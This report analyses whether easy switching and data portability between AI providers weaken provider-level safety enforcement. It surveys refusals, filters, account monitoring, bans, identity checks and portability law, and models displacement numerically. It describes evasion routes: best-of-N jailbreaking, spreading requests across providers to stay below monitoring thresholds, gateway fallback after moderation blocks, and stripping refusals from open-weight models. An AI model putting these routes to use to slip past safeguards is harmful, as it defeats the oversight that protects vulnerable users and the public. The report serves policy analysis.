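# Does easy switching between AI models undermine provider-level safety enforcement?

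## What do AI providers enforce, and what does it mean to switch?

OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) each publish a list of banned uses for their AI models and enforce it. The model may refuse a request, a filter may cut off an answer, or the company may close the account. These measures apply only within one company's service, so a person who is refused there can open an account elsewhere. Some laws and products make it easier to switch between AI models, mostly to keep the market competitive. Whether they also weaken safety enforcement depends a good deal on what that enforcement consists of and who is switching.

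Here, a provider is any company that offers an AI model through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model.

### What a usage policy forbids

A usage policy is a provider's published rules on what people may not use its models for. Providers make these rules binding by writing them into their terms of service or a model's licence. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. The most common were bans on disinformation and on harassment, each found in 26 developers' policies, while only seven developers named weapons. Klyman also separates rules for the user from rules for the model. For instance, many developers train their models to be polite, but none of them punishes a user for asking for something rude.

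OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit weapons development, malicious hacking, fraud and the promotion of suicide, as well as academic dishonesty, political campaigning and real-money gambling. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* overlaps with most of this and also bans sexually explicit content. It allows some other uses only under certain conditions. A firm that has Claude recommend a medical treatment or a credit decision must have a qualified person review the recommendation, and must tell the individual that AI played a part. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, sets shorter and more loosely worded rules for Grok in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). It asks users to "be a good human" and bans bioweapons, hacking, the sexualisation of children and the "nudifying" of real people. It has no general ban on sexual material, so an erotic story about invented adults breaks Anthropic's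 rules but not SpaceXSI's.

Large customers can negotiate terms that differ from the published rules. OpenAI grants chosen partners exceptions case by case, and Anthropic may write different restrictions into contracts with government bodies.

### The layers of enforcement

Enforcement begins with training the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's safety staff work with the training teams so that Claude learns to decline help with illegal activities, recognise attempts to write malicious code, and tell a conversation about a painful subject from an attempt to do harm. The model decides whether to refuse based on the text it is given, and cannot check who is typing or what they will do with the answer. Some harmful requests also contain no sign of harm. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley,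 2024) gives the example of a phishing email that looks identical to an innocent one.

Refusals have one advantage over every later layer: they are part of the model, so they go wherever it goes. Amazon and Google host Claude on their own cloud platforms, where Anthropic, under its service terms, generally has no access to what customers type or receive, but the refusals still work. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, the developer has little besides refusals and the terms of a licence. People can remove even the refusals, and in 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no reliable way to stop them from altering such a model for harmful ends.

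Providers run filters around the model that check its inputs and outputs. Anthropic uses additional copies of Claude, which it calls classifiers, each set up to detect one kind of violation during the conversation. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can give Claude extra instructions that steer the answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer altogether. Anthropic also compares digital fingerprints of images that users upload to its own products with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Users may not be able to tell a filter from a refusal, but OpenAI's help pages distinguish system-level safeguards, which block, slow or reroute a request before completion, from model-level refusals, in which the model responds by declining.

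Filters make mistakes, and Anthropic tells users that hitting a block does not in itself mean they have broken a rule. Filters also tend to judge one exchange at a time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets through. Each attempt on its own may look like just an odd question.

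Providers monitor accounts over time to catch misuse that isn't visible in a single exchange. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together, which can expose an influence operation whose messages each look harmless. Its investigators also compare an account's activity with typical patterns and watch hacker forums. Monitoring accounts over time requires stored records, but many business customers have bought zero data retention, a service under which the provider stores none.

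That conflict became public in 2026. From June 9, Anthropic required 30 days' storage of prompts and outputs for its most capable models on every platform that offered them. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. On August 19, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged that the company's existing checks on zero-retention customers examined each interaction separately. It previewed a system that looks across interactions but shows OpenAI staff only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two companies' terms. Anthropic revised its terms on September 1, a change that PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* attributed to customers' objections. Under the new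 arrangement, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the logs can be stored in the customer's own cloud account. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them.

So the provider, by design, sees only part of what its largest customers do, and it can see even less of people who use its models through other companies' products. A developer who builds an app on Claude decides whether to pass user IDs to Anthropic, and without them Anthropic may be able to trace a violation to the app but not to the user. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) likewise warns that the company may know less about the user and the purpose of a request when customers reach its models through third-party platforms. Neither company sees conversations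 on a competitor's service, except what appears in published threat reports and similar sources.

A provider that believes someone has broken its rules can act against their account. Anthropic may warn the user, or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. Google can go further because the same account also covers its other services. Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations can lead to restrictions on a person's whole Google account. Because banned users can open new accounts, providers also prohibit evading bans. Anthropic forbids using a new or borrowed account to get around a ban, and lending an account to someone it has banned. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) prohibits users from returning after the company has removed them.

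A user banned for breaking these rules normally loses access only to that provider's service. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that no model developer had tried to enforce its terms through damages or court orders, though some accounts had been suspended. They also point out that terms can bind only people who deal with the company. The standing exception is child sexual abuse material, which providers such as OpenAI and SpaceXSI report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house.

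Identity checks are the newest layer of enforcement, and providers use them mainly for capabilities that are useful to both defenders and attackers. OpenAI argues that cybersecurity risk depends on the user as well as the model, so its Daybreak programme offers vetted people models that refuse less. An individual applicant needs a paid plan, identity verification and a physical security key that meets a set standard. OpenAI reserves reduced refusals on its Astra model for a higher tier, Daybreak Red. Anthropic runs comparable programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Where it checks identity, a person shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and an organisation gives its registration number, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

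An identity check is the only layer of enforcement that ties a decision to a person, but most users of most models never face one, and somebody who fails the Daybreak check can still use ordinary ChatGPT. Anthropic also promises not to share identity data outside its verification and fraud-prevention partners unless the law requires it. This protects privacy, but it means that the next provider a person tries won't learn from Anthropic that they failed a check.

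### Switching and its relatives

Switching means leaving one AI provider for another. The switching cost is the money, time and history that a user gives up by doing so. For a chatbot, the money is usually a monthly subscription that the user can cancel. The lost history may matter more to the user, since it includes months of conversations and whatever the assistant has learned about their work and habits.

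Many people don't have to leave one AI provider to use another, because they can use several at once, which is called multi-homing. If ChatGPT refuses a request, someone who also has Gemini open can try it there without cancelling or moving anything. Software companies can multi-home through a model gateway, a service that passes requests to many providers' models through one interface and one account. Providers have begun to police these gateways. Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has required platforms to get its approval before giving third parties direct access to its models, and Anthropic bans unauthorised resale of Claude.

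Data portability is a user's ability to move their data from one service to another, for example by downloading a photo library from one storage company and uploading it to a rival. Interoperability is the ability of rival products to work with the same device, platform or software. A familiar example is wireless headphones that pair with another maker's phone. A more contested example is an AI assistant that can read the calendar and send messages on a phone built by a competitor. Portability makes it easier to leave a product, and interoperability affects how well its replacement works.

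Both affect contestability, which is how easily a rival can enter a market and win customers from established companies. A village with a single bakery may still get decent bread at a fair price if the baker knows that anyone could rent the empty shop across the road. The threat of losing customers disciplines the baker, whether or not many ever leave.

### Who is doing the switching

Only some of the people who switch providers are evading a ban. Four kinds of user should be considered separately, because the same change in how easy it is to switch may affect them quite differently.

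A determined misuser wants a particular harmful result and will work for it. Anthropic describes misuse spread over many sessions and accounts, sometimes with credentials stolen from business customers. Signing up with another provider takes little effort for someone prepared to do that, so whether they switch depends mostly on whether the other provider's model would be useful to them.

Casual rule-breakers want something a policy forbids, but they don't want it very much. Examples are a student who wants a finished essay and a Claude user who wants an erotic story. A small inconvenience could deter many of them. In a post with the same title as the 2024 study, Klyman argues that most users are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy even where enforcement has gaps.

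Some safeguards exist to protect vulnerable users, such as teenagers or adults in a mental health crisis. For these users, a good safeguard is often something other than a refusal. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on how Claude should respond to talk of self-harm, partly so that the model would not simply shut the conversation down. Other products offer less protection. Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, assessed Grok in January and found that, except after the most explicit mentions of self-harm, the chatbot did not direct users to help or to trusted adults. A teenager who changes apps because a friend recommended one could lose a protection without breaking a rule or meeting a refusal.

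The business or government customer has bargaining power that the other three lack. Anthropic consulted more than a hundred customers about its revised monitoring, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Such a customer may want a different provider for reasons unrelated to misuse, such as a legal duty to keep client records under its own control. Its choice also affects everyone who uses the products it has built.

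### The case for easy switching, and the worry

The economic argument for easy switching is old and applies to AI as well as to banks or phone companies. Customers who can easily leave can refuse a price rise. They can also move when a rival releases a better model, which rewards companies for improving their products rather than trapping existing customers.

Easy switching also helps people leave a bad provider, which is partly a safety benefit. A parent who learns how Grok handles self-harm can move a child to something better, and is more likely to do so if switching takes ten minutes rather than a weekend. Providers also make mistakes in enforcement. OpenAI removed access from some Daybreak users after it found a fault in its own verification process; it apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. SpaceXSI reserves the right to withdraw its service for no reason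 where the law permits. Klyman observes that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use, rarely explain how they enforce it, and also use these policies to hold off competitors. A security researcher whom a filter keeps blocking by mistake, or a customer who has lost an account and an appeal, has little protection against such decisions except the ability to switch providers.

The safety concern is that easy switching also helps people whom a provider had good reason to refuse, and that some users may lose a protection without noticing. If enough of the blocked activity continues at a less strict provider, the stricter provider's refusals, filters and bans will displace more harm than they prevent.

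## What can a user take to another AI model, and what does the law require?

Someone who leaves ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini may want to take their chat history (the transcripts of past conversations) and their memory (the short profile of facts and preferences that the assistant consults in later chats). Companies now offer tools for moving both, though the law has played a smaller part in this than one might expect.

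### Moving chats and memory by hand

To move a chat history from ChatGPT to Gemini, the user first requests an export under the data controls in ChatGPT's settings. OpenAI emails a link to a ZIP file, which can take up to seven days to arrive, according to TechCabal's *4 easy steps to move your ChatGPT memory to Claude*. The user then uploads the file through the import option in Gemini's settings. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* gives a limit of 5 GB per file and five files a day, and warns that the process may take up to a day. The user can then search the old conversations in Gemini and continue them. Claude's export works in much the same way.

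Users can transfer memory faster. They paste a prompt from Google into their old chatbot, which writes a description of them that they then paste into Gemini. Android Authority noted when the feature came out that Gemini has no direct link to its rivals. Google therefore doesn't need OpenAI's cooperation, and OpenAI could hardly block the transfer without stopping ChatGPT from telling people what it remembers about them.

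Google launched both tools on March 26, 2026. That day, *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) presented them as a way to avoid starting again with an assistant that doesn't know you, which it called "daunting". Google promoted them again on November 19 in *How to transfer your chat history into Gemini* (2026).

Claude accepts only the summary. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt for the old assistant to list everything it has stored or learned about the user, in the user's own words where possible, from their job and family to the corrections they have made to its behaviour. Claude then saves the key points as separate entries. Its memory concentrates on work, so it may drop personal details, and Anthropic still calls the feature experimental. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* suggests running the prompt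 in ChatGPT's slower "Thinking" mode to get a fuller summary. The transfer therefore depends on what the old assistant writes in one response, and a second attempt might produce something different.

A user leaving Claude can ask it to write out its memories verbatim, then paste the text anywhere, including into a ChatGPT conversation.

None of these tools makes it easy to take some conversations and leave others behind. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, built a free program called Selective Memory for this purpose. According to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), the program reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file on the user's own computer and uses keywords and simple patterns to flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. The user decides what to keep and what to black out, then saves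 a clean file for the new service. The program is more a demonstration than a consumer product, because the user has to install the programming language Python and go through the conversations one at a time. CDT hopes the large AI companies will build something similar into their own export and import pages.

All this takes about an hour of work and perhaps a week of waiting, but users can start using the new assistant in the meantime.

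### How developers change models

Companies that build products on AI models have a different problem. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The future of AI hinges on data portability and APIs* (2025) separates the two markets. People who use a chatbot directly need to be able to move their data, whereas a business that has built a product on somebody else's model needs to be able to swap the model without rebuilding the product. (The Initiative is a non-profit that works with technology companies on data transfers.)

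A program sends each request to a model's API in a set format, to a web address, with a key that identifies the paying customer. OpenAI's format became popular early, and many competitors accept it. Google offers a compatible address for Gemini, and Anthropic has offered one for Claude. In the simplest case, a developer changes the address, the key and the model name, and leaves the rest of the program alone. Compatibility is rarely perfect, because features that exist at only one provider may do nothing at another.

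A developer who uses a model gateway can switch models by changing only the model's name in the request. Gateways can also switch models automatically. OpenRouter, for example, has offered a fallback setting in which the developer lists models in order of preference and the gateway tries the next one if the first returns an error. Its documentation has listed moderation blocks among those errors, along with outages and usage limits.

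Most customers use fallback to keep a product running, but it also means that one provider's filter can cause a request to be sent to another provider without anyone deciding to switch. Whether this happens depends on which layer of enforcement stopped the request. A filter that blocks a request usually returns an error, which triggers the fallback. If the model itself declines in its reply, the gateway treats the refusal as an ordinary answer, and the request generally goes no further unless the developer has written code to detect refusals.

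The newest import tools are for people who use AI agents, which carry out longer tasks such as writing software. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could at first import only from Anthropic's Claude Code. *The /import Expansion in v0.145* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a version released on July 21, 2026, which added imports from Cursor, another coding tool. The import now covers settings, plugins, past sessions, commands and project memories, as well as connections to outside tools made through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that many AI products share. The newsletter genaiunplugged found the same import in ChatGPT Work, where chats from the previous 30 days become ChatGPT chats.

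Users can import their setup without leaving the old provider. OpenAI's *Import to Codex* says that importing neither changes nor deletes the existing setup. The French site Developpez.com reported in *ChatGPT Work et Codex permettent désormais aux utilisateurs d'importer des projets* that users can also turn on automatic updates, which would suit somebody who wants to keep using both providers. These tools therefore help with multi-homing at least as much as with switching.

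### What is hard to move

Prompts are easy to copy, but they don't always work as well on another model. A business may spend months rewording its instructions until one model handles its insurance claims or customer complaints reliably. Another model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the business has to test everything again. The Data Transfer Initiative makes a similar point about personal data, saying that the same imported history can lead to different inferences and behaviour because the underlying models differ.

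Fine-tuned models are even harder to move. In fine-tuning, a customer supplies examples of the answers it wants, and the provider uses them to adjust a copy of its model. The customer keeps the examples, but the adjusted model normally stays on the provider's servers, so a customer that leaves has to pay for the training again elsewhere and may get a different result. A customer that fine-tuned an open-weight model can take the adjusted model with it.

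Agent setups transfer only partly. OpenAI's *Migrate to Codex* says that some have no clean equivalent in Codex, in which case Codex opens a new conversation to help the user finish the migration. Plugins may need to be authorised again. A developer who has published a plugin for Claude must submit it to OpenAI separately, because listings and approvals in Claude's marketplace don't carry over.

Several groups want a shared format for memory, which would cut some of this work, but companies don't have to adopt one. Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia (2026) propose an open standard in *Memory Belongs to the User*, objecting that each company stores memory in its own incompatible form. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has proposed the Human Context Protocol, under which people would hold their memory themselves and share parts of it with the tools they choose. The Data Transfer Initiative and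 the AI company Inflection have published a common format for conversation histories.

The remaining obstacles to switching mostly affect customers who have built a lot on one model. Someone who has no saved history or fine-tuned model and only wants to ask one forbidden question faces almost none of them.

### What the GDPR adds

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right to data portability since May 2018. A person can obtain a copy of the personal data they have provided to a company, in a structured, commonly used, machine-readable format, and pass it to another company without hindrance. They can also have the first company send it directly to the second "where technically feasible". The right applies when the company processes the data by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract, as is the case for most chatbot accounts. The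 company normally has a month to respond to a request.

The right covers only data the user has "provided". European data protection authorities read this to include data a company observes while someone uses its service, such as an activity log, but not what the company infers from that data. A chatbot user's own messages are clearly covered. It is less clear whether the model's replies are covered, or the profile the assistant has built of the user. The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026), an anonymous guide, concludes that an AI system's outputs often fall outside the right. OpenAI and Anthropic let users export whole conversations anyway.

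People and companies seem to have made limited use of Article 20. In 2020 the European Commission, reviewing the GDPR's first two years, described the right's potential as "still not fully used". Syrmoudis and colleagues (2021), in *Data Portability between Online Services*, tested exports and imports at 182 online services and found no working infrastructure for direct transfers between them. The most visited services let users export more data and accepted more imports than their smaller rivals did. The study measured what companies offered, so it gives little indication of how many people asked for their data. The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI, where downloads are now common but direct transfers remain rare. The Initiative doubts that technical difficulty still justifies the lack of direct transfers.

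American rights of this kind also work unevenly. Privacy laws in many states now let residents request their personal data from companies, but Consumer Reports' *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data* found that a quarter of companies and a third of data brokers failed to fulfil such requests.

The GDPR deserves some credit for how easily users can export their data. The Data Transfer Initiative argues that it helped create a general expectation that people can at least download their data, and companies built download pages that serve users well beyond Europe. But Article 20 doesn't oblige any company to accept a new user's files, and Google and Anthropic built their import tools because they wanted the customers. Google's rollout supports this, because its tools launched in March 2026 without the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where portability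 rights are strongest. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reported the extension to European users only later. If the law had been the main cause, Europeans would probably have had the tools first.

Article 20 has no exception for banned users, so in the EU they can still request their chats for as long as the company keeps them. They may not be able to use the memory route, because it requires the user to put a question to the old assistant, and Google lists access to the old platform among the things an importer needs. The right to request chats helps someone who lost years of work to a mistaken ban, but it also helps someone the provider was right to remove. However, a user who was rightly banned gets back only a record of old conversations, which they hardly need in order to try the same request elsewhere.

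### The EU Data Act and AI services

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, includes rules on switching between cloud services. A provider must let a customer leave on no more than two months' notice, normally complete the move within 30 days after that, and hand over the customer's exportable data. The provider may charge no more than its own costs for the switch until January 12, 2027, and nothing after that date. The Act also has rules to help customers run two services side by side.

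These duties apply to "data processing services", which the Act defines broadly as on-demand access over a network to a shared and scalable pool of computing resources. The definition doesn't mention AI models. A model rented through an API seems to fit, because the customer uses the provider's servers on demand, and a chatbot subscription may fit too. A provider could argue that it sells answers rather than computing resources, but that argument looks weaker because the Act is meant to cover finished software delivered over the internet as well as bare servers.

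Even on that reading, the Act would change less for AI than for ordinary cloud storage. Exportable data includes the customer's inputs and outputs but excludes material protected as the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets. A business could recover its prompts, its logs and the examples it supplied for fine-tuning, but it would have trouble claiming the fine-tuned model itself. The Act's most demanding rule, that the old provider help the customer get comparable results at the new one, applies only to basic infrastructure such as servers and storage. Most developers who use models through an API pay for each request, so they can already stop without notice. The Act matters more to large customers with long contracts, who also have the most to lose from a badly handled move.

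### Laws that might reach chatbots later

Utah's Digital Choice Act is the American law that comes closest to requiring portability between AI models. Passed in 2025 and effective July 1, 2026, it places substantial portability duties on social media companies. It covers services where users post and share content with each other, which excludes an ordinary chatbot. The Data Transfer Initiative, which takes no position on regulation, wrote in March 2026 that the act had run into controversy and practical difficulties, and that several other states had considered similar laws. It could imagine lawmakers combining their interests in portability and AI in the future.

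Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier had called for this a year earlier in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Are Charting a Path to Lock Users in for Life* (2025). They wanted states to require "free and frictionless movement from one model to another" and let the companies choose the technical means. They worried that an assistant that remembers someone's career plans, love life and vices becomes very hard to leave, even for a better one. They would allow a barrier where a transfer would expose a person's data to an untrustworthy third party. That exception protects the user from the new provider but doesn't address the case in which the old provider had reason to worry about the user.

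In their March 2025 article, Skrmetti and Frazier accused AI companies of trying to stop users from taking their profiles elsewhere. Within about a year, Google and Anthropic were both advertising ways to do it. Companies trying to win customers have a reason to make imports easy, but a future market leader might be less willing to support transfers.

In Europe, the most likely route to stronger data portability is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places special duties on very large platforms that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. For the services the DMA covers, a gatekeeper must give users free, continuous and real-time access to their data, which goes well beyond emailing them a ZIP file. During the Commission's review of the DMA, the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, and other commenters asked it to designate virtual assistants and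 chatbots. The EU's order on Android concerns what rival assistants can do on a phone, not the movement of chat histories. If the Commission did designate a chatbot, a user could in principle keep their data continuously synchronized between two assistants, which companies don't offer consumers today.

### What stays behind

Google's import instructions cover preferences, facts and past chats. Neither Google's instructions nor Anthropic's mention bans, warnings or parental settings. Article 20 of the GDPR doesn't oblige a provider to pass on a ban or a misuse flag, because it covers only data the person provided, and these are the company's judgments about the person. EU residents may be able to learn of such a flag through their separate right of access, but that right is theirs, not the next provider's, and few people would volunteer the result.

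Existing checks on transfers are meant to keep personal data away from careless or dishonest recipients. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) recommends that both companies in a direct transfer vet each other's privacy, security and openness with users, and confirm that the user is who they claim to be. A company could pass all of these checks and still have very loose rules on what its model will help with.

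Users also cannot take a good reputation with them. A security researcher whom OpenAI has vetted for its less restricted cybersecurity models has to start again at Anthropic, and a plugin developer has to obtain new marketplace approvals. This makes switching harder for some of the people providers have most reason to trust, while a banned user looks like any other new customer to the next company.

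Parental settings apply to an account or a family group within one company's service. A parent can link their account to a teenager's ChatGPT account and set quiet hours or reduce sensitive content, but those limits don't apply when the teenager opens a different app. Google blocks under-18s and supervised accounts from using its import tool. This keeps teenagers from moving their old chats to Gemini but doesn't restrict which other chatbots they can use.

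Signs of a crisis can transfer to another model because they can be in the conversations themselves. If someone spends a month telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and then uploads the full archive to Gemini, the archive includes those messages. Google says it uses imported chats to protect its users, improve its services and train its models, but it doesn't describe any check for people at risk when an archive is uploaded. Anything ChatGPT's safety systems had concluded about the person doesn't transfer. A summary transfers even less than an archive. Anthropic's prompt for creating one asks for instructions, projects, preferences and personal details but not for a record of distress, and Claude may discard personal details unrelated to work.

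Privacy tools widen this gap, for good reasons. Selective Memory flags health conversations so people can remove them, and Anthropic tells users they can edit its prompt to leave out anything sensitive. Someone who has had a breakdown may well not want a new company to know, and the new assistant will then treat them like any other new user.

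## How could easier switching weaken enforcement, and by how much?

Easier switching could weaken a provider's enforcement in four ways. Blocked users can take the same request to another company. A person who spreads their activity over several providers lets each see only part of it. Someone who opens an account with a new provider starts with a clean record. A provider that fears losing customers may loosen its own rules. The first effect is the easiest to quantify, and its formula also helps in judging the other three.

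### Blocked users who move

Suppose some people try to use provider A's model for something harmful that A forbids. Provider A blocks a share b of these attempts. People retry a share m of the blocked attempts with provider B, which blocks a share c of those. Each success at B does k times as much harm as a success at A, where k is below 1 if B's model is less useful for the purpose and above 1 if it is more useful.

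The displacement rate, d, is the share of the harm blocked at A that happens through B instead. A blocked attempt still leads to harm if the person moves and B lets the request through, so:

d = m(1 − c)k

A's enforcement stops a share b of the harm on its own service, but a share d of that returns through B. The share of harm that A prevents overall is therefore:

b(1 − d)

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Provider A blocks 90% of attempts (b = 0.9), and half of the blocked attempts move to provider B (m = 0.5). B blocks 20% of those (c = 0.2), and a success at B does 60% as much harm as one at A (k = 0.6). Out of 1,000 attempts, A blocks 900, and 450 of these move to B. B blocks 90 and lets 360 through, which do as much harm as 216 successes at A. The displacement rate is 216 divided by 900, or 0.24. Including the 100 attempts that A missed, the total harm equals 316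 successes at A, so A prevents 68.4% of the harm, although it would record a 90% block rate in its own logs.

If only half as many people moved, with m at 0.25, A would prevent 79.2%. If m stayed at 0.5 but B blocked 90% of the requests, A would prevent 87.3%. The second change looks more effective partly because it is bigger, cutting the share of requests that B lets through to an eighth of what it was. Discouraging movement alone would have to reduce m to about 0.06 to get the same result.

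The displacement rate can also exceed 1. If B's model is much better for the harmful purpose, A's refusal may do more harm than good by sending people to it. With m at 0.95 and c at 0.2, the rate exceeds 1 once k passes about 1.3.

The values of c and k depend heavily on which model people switch to. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that how much help a would-be criminal got depended more on the model than on the other factors tested. Models with weaker safeguards helped more, but even the most helpful rarely did better than basic information from the internet. For the crimes and models in that study, many people who got past B's safeguards would therefore have gained little.

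### Which users a switching law would affect

A law that makes switching easier mainly raises m, and it can raise m less when more blocked users already move. Most determined misusers move anyway, so suppose the law raises their m from 0.95 to 0.97. Casual rule-breakers give up more often, so suppose their m rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The table shows the results with b and k unchanged.

| Illustrative case | m | c | d | Harm prevented |
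|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 68.4% |
| Half as many users move | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 79.2% |
| B blocks 90% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 87.3% |
| Determined misusers, before the law | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 49.0% |
| Determined misusers, after the law | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 48.1% |
| Casual rule-breakers, before the law | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 85.7% |
| Casual rule-breakers, after the law | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 77.0% |

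The law lowers the share of harm prevented by about 0.9 percentage points among determined misusers and about 8.6 points among casual ones. Each share is of that group's own harm, though, and a ghostwritten essay does far less damage than working ransomware. The drop is about ten times as large for casual misusers, so the drop for determined misusers would matter more if they could do more than about ten times as much total harm.

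Data portability is also unlikely to produce a 20-point rise among casual users, because one-off requests need no stored history. Easy access to a second assistant, such as one that opens from the same button on a phone, would matter more, but that access depends on interoperability rather than on moving data.

Many people already have a second assistant. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey in which 82.4% of the 170 active users who gave complete answers used at least two AI models, with an average of 2.83 platforms. The survey is small and concerns ordinary use, so it doesn't show how many people would try their second assistant after a refusal. But most of these respondents could already do so without a law that made it easier to open another account.

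Portability matters most where accumulated context is valuable. Someone running a romance scam for months may have built up invented identities, scripts and notes on each victim. An agent working on a long hacking project may depend on stored code and tool connections. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) identifies stored memory and each provider's own format for calling tools as sources of lock-in, which shared protocols reduce but don't remove. Such misusers might put up with some refusals rather than start again with another provider, but import tools reduce the work of moving.

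For developers who use an API, part of the cost of moving a long history to a new provider is a lost discount, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored in a cache. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the charge for a history that a DeepSeek model had cached with the charge for sending the same history to a Qwen model for the first time. At 200,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure text), the Qwen charge was about 26 times as high, though it was 44% lower than DeepSeek's charge for the same text without a cache. The new provider starts its own cache after the first request, so this cost would do little to stop a misuser who expects to profit.

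The lock-in that Skrmetti and Frazier feared may be strongest for vulnerable users. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues, without measuring the effect, that intimate disclosures and coping routines make an assistant psychologically hard to leave, and that strong portability rights would make leaving easier. If so, portability could help a distressed teenager leave an assistant whether its protections are good or bad.

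### What the formula leaves out

The formula has only one destination, B, but someone whom B refuses can try a third provider. That changes the most encouraging result in the table. Suppose B blocks 90% of requests, but a third provider, as capable as B, blocks only 20%, and everyone who moves tries both. If the two providers' decisions are independent, 82% of the requests that move get through at least one of them. A then prevents about 68% of the harm, roughly what it did before B became stricter. Stricter rules at B help only to the extent that users don't know about the laxer provider or don't bother to try it.

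The formula also leaves out misusers who start at B. As misusers learn which provider is laxest, more of them may go there first and never send a request to A. The 68.4% in the example is a share of only the harm attempted through A, so it overstates A's effect on misuse overall. The formula also understates the benefit of stricter rules at B, which would stop some of the people who start there as well as some who move from A.

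Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, asked when a company could lower its safeguards to a rival's level without increasing the total risk of misuse. If the models are equally capable, bad actors would have to know about the rival's riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues questioned whether the first two conditions would always hold and thought the third was unlikely to. A strict provider therefore probably prevents some harm even when a competitor is lax.

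Accidents fit the formula less well than misuse. People in crisis usually aren't looking for a chatbot that will encourage suicide, so a company whose chatbot handles the conversation well doesn't drive them to a competitor. Williams and colleagues expect such harms to grow with the number of people exposed to poorly protected models. A lax rival therefore doesn't cancel out A's protections for the users who stay with A. Easier switching puts only the users who leave at risk, and they usually leave for ordinary reasons such as price.

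### Each provider sees only part of the activity

A provider that monitors accounts over time relies on suspicious requests adding up. Suppose every provider investigates an account after ten of them. Someone who makes 24 such requests at one company will trigger an investigation, but could avoid one by making eight at each of three companies. Splitting requests this way lowers b, the share that A blocks in the formula, even if A's rules and staff stay the same. If b fell from 0.9 to 0.8 in the starting example, A would prevent 60.8% of the harm instead of 68.4%, a loss nearly as large as the one the switching law caused among casual users.

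Splitting a task across models can also make each part look harmless. A fraudster might ask one model for an ordinary customer database and another for persuasive messages, and neither provider would see the scheme. Williams and colleagues warn that models with different strengths may enable more harm together than any one could alone. The misuser needs accounts with several providers at once, so easy multi-homing helps them more than being able to leave a provider easily.

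Banks have the same difficulty with money laundering, and researchers have tried to measure it. *Project Hertha*, run by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub with the Bank of England, simulated 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks and planted 2,000 laundering schemes. Banks working alone identified 44% of the illicit accounts. The payment system's operator, which could see transfers between banks but knew less about each customer, identified 39%. When the banks could also use the operator's findings, they caught 12% more illicit accounts, or roughly 49% of the total. The improvement reached 26% for types of scheme absent from the detection software's training data.

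*Project Aurora Phase 2*, an earlier BIS experiment, found a larger effect, with analysis across institutions and borders detecting three times as much money laundering and cutting false alarms by up to 80%. Both projects used synthetic data, so the figures depend on how realistic the planted schemes were.

AI providers may find it harder than banks do to see activity that spans several companies. Money that moves between two banks usually passes through a payment system, whose operator can see both ends of the transfer. When someone uses both ChatGPT and Claude, nothing needs to pass between OpenAI and Anthropic. The operator of a model gateway could see requests to both, but only those its own customers send through it.

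### A new account starts with a clean record

A ban or a warning discourages misuse partly because it continues to affect the user afterwards. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses what happens when people can escape a bad reputation by changing their names. In its model, strangers meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other person loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything.

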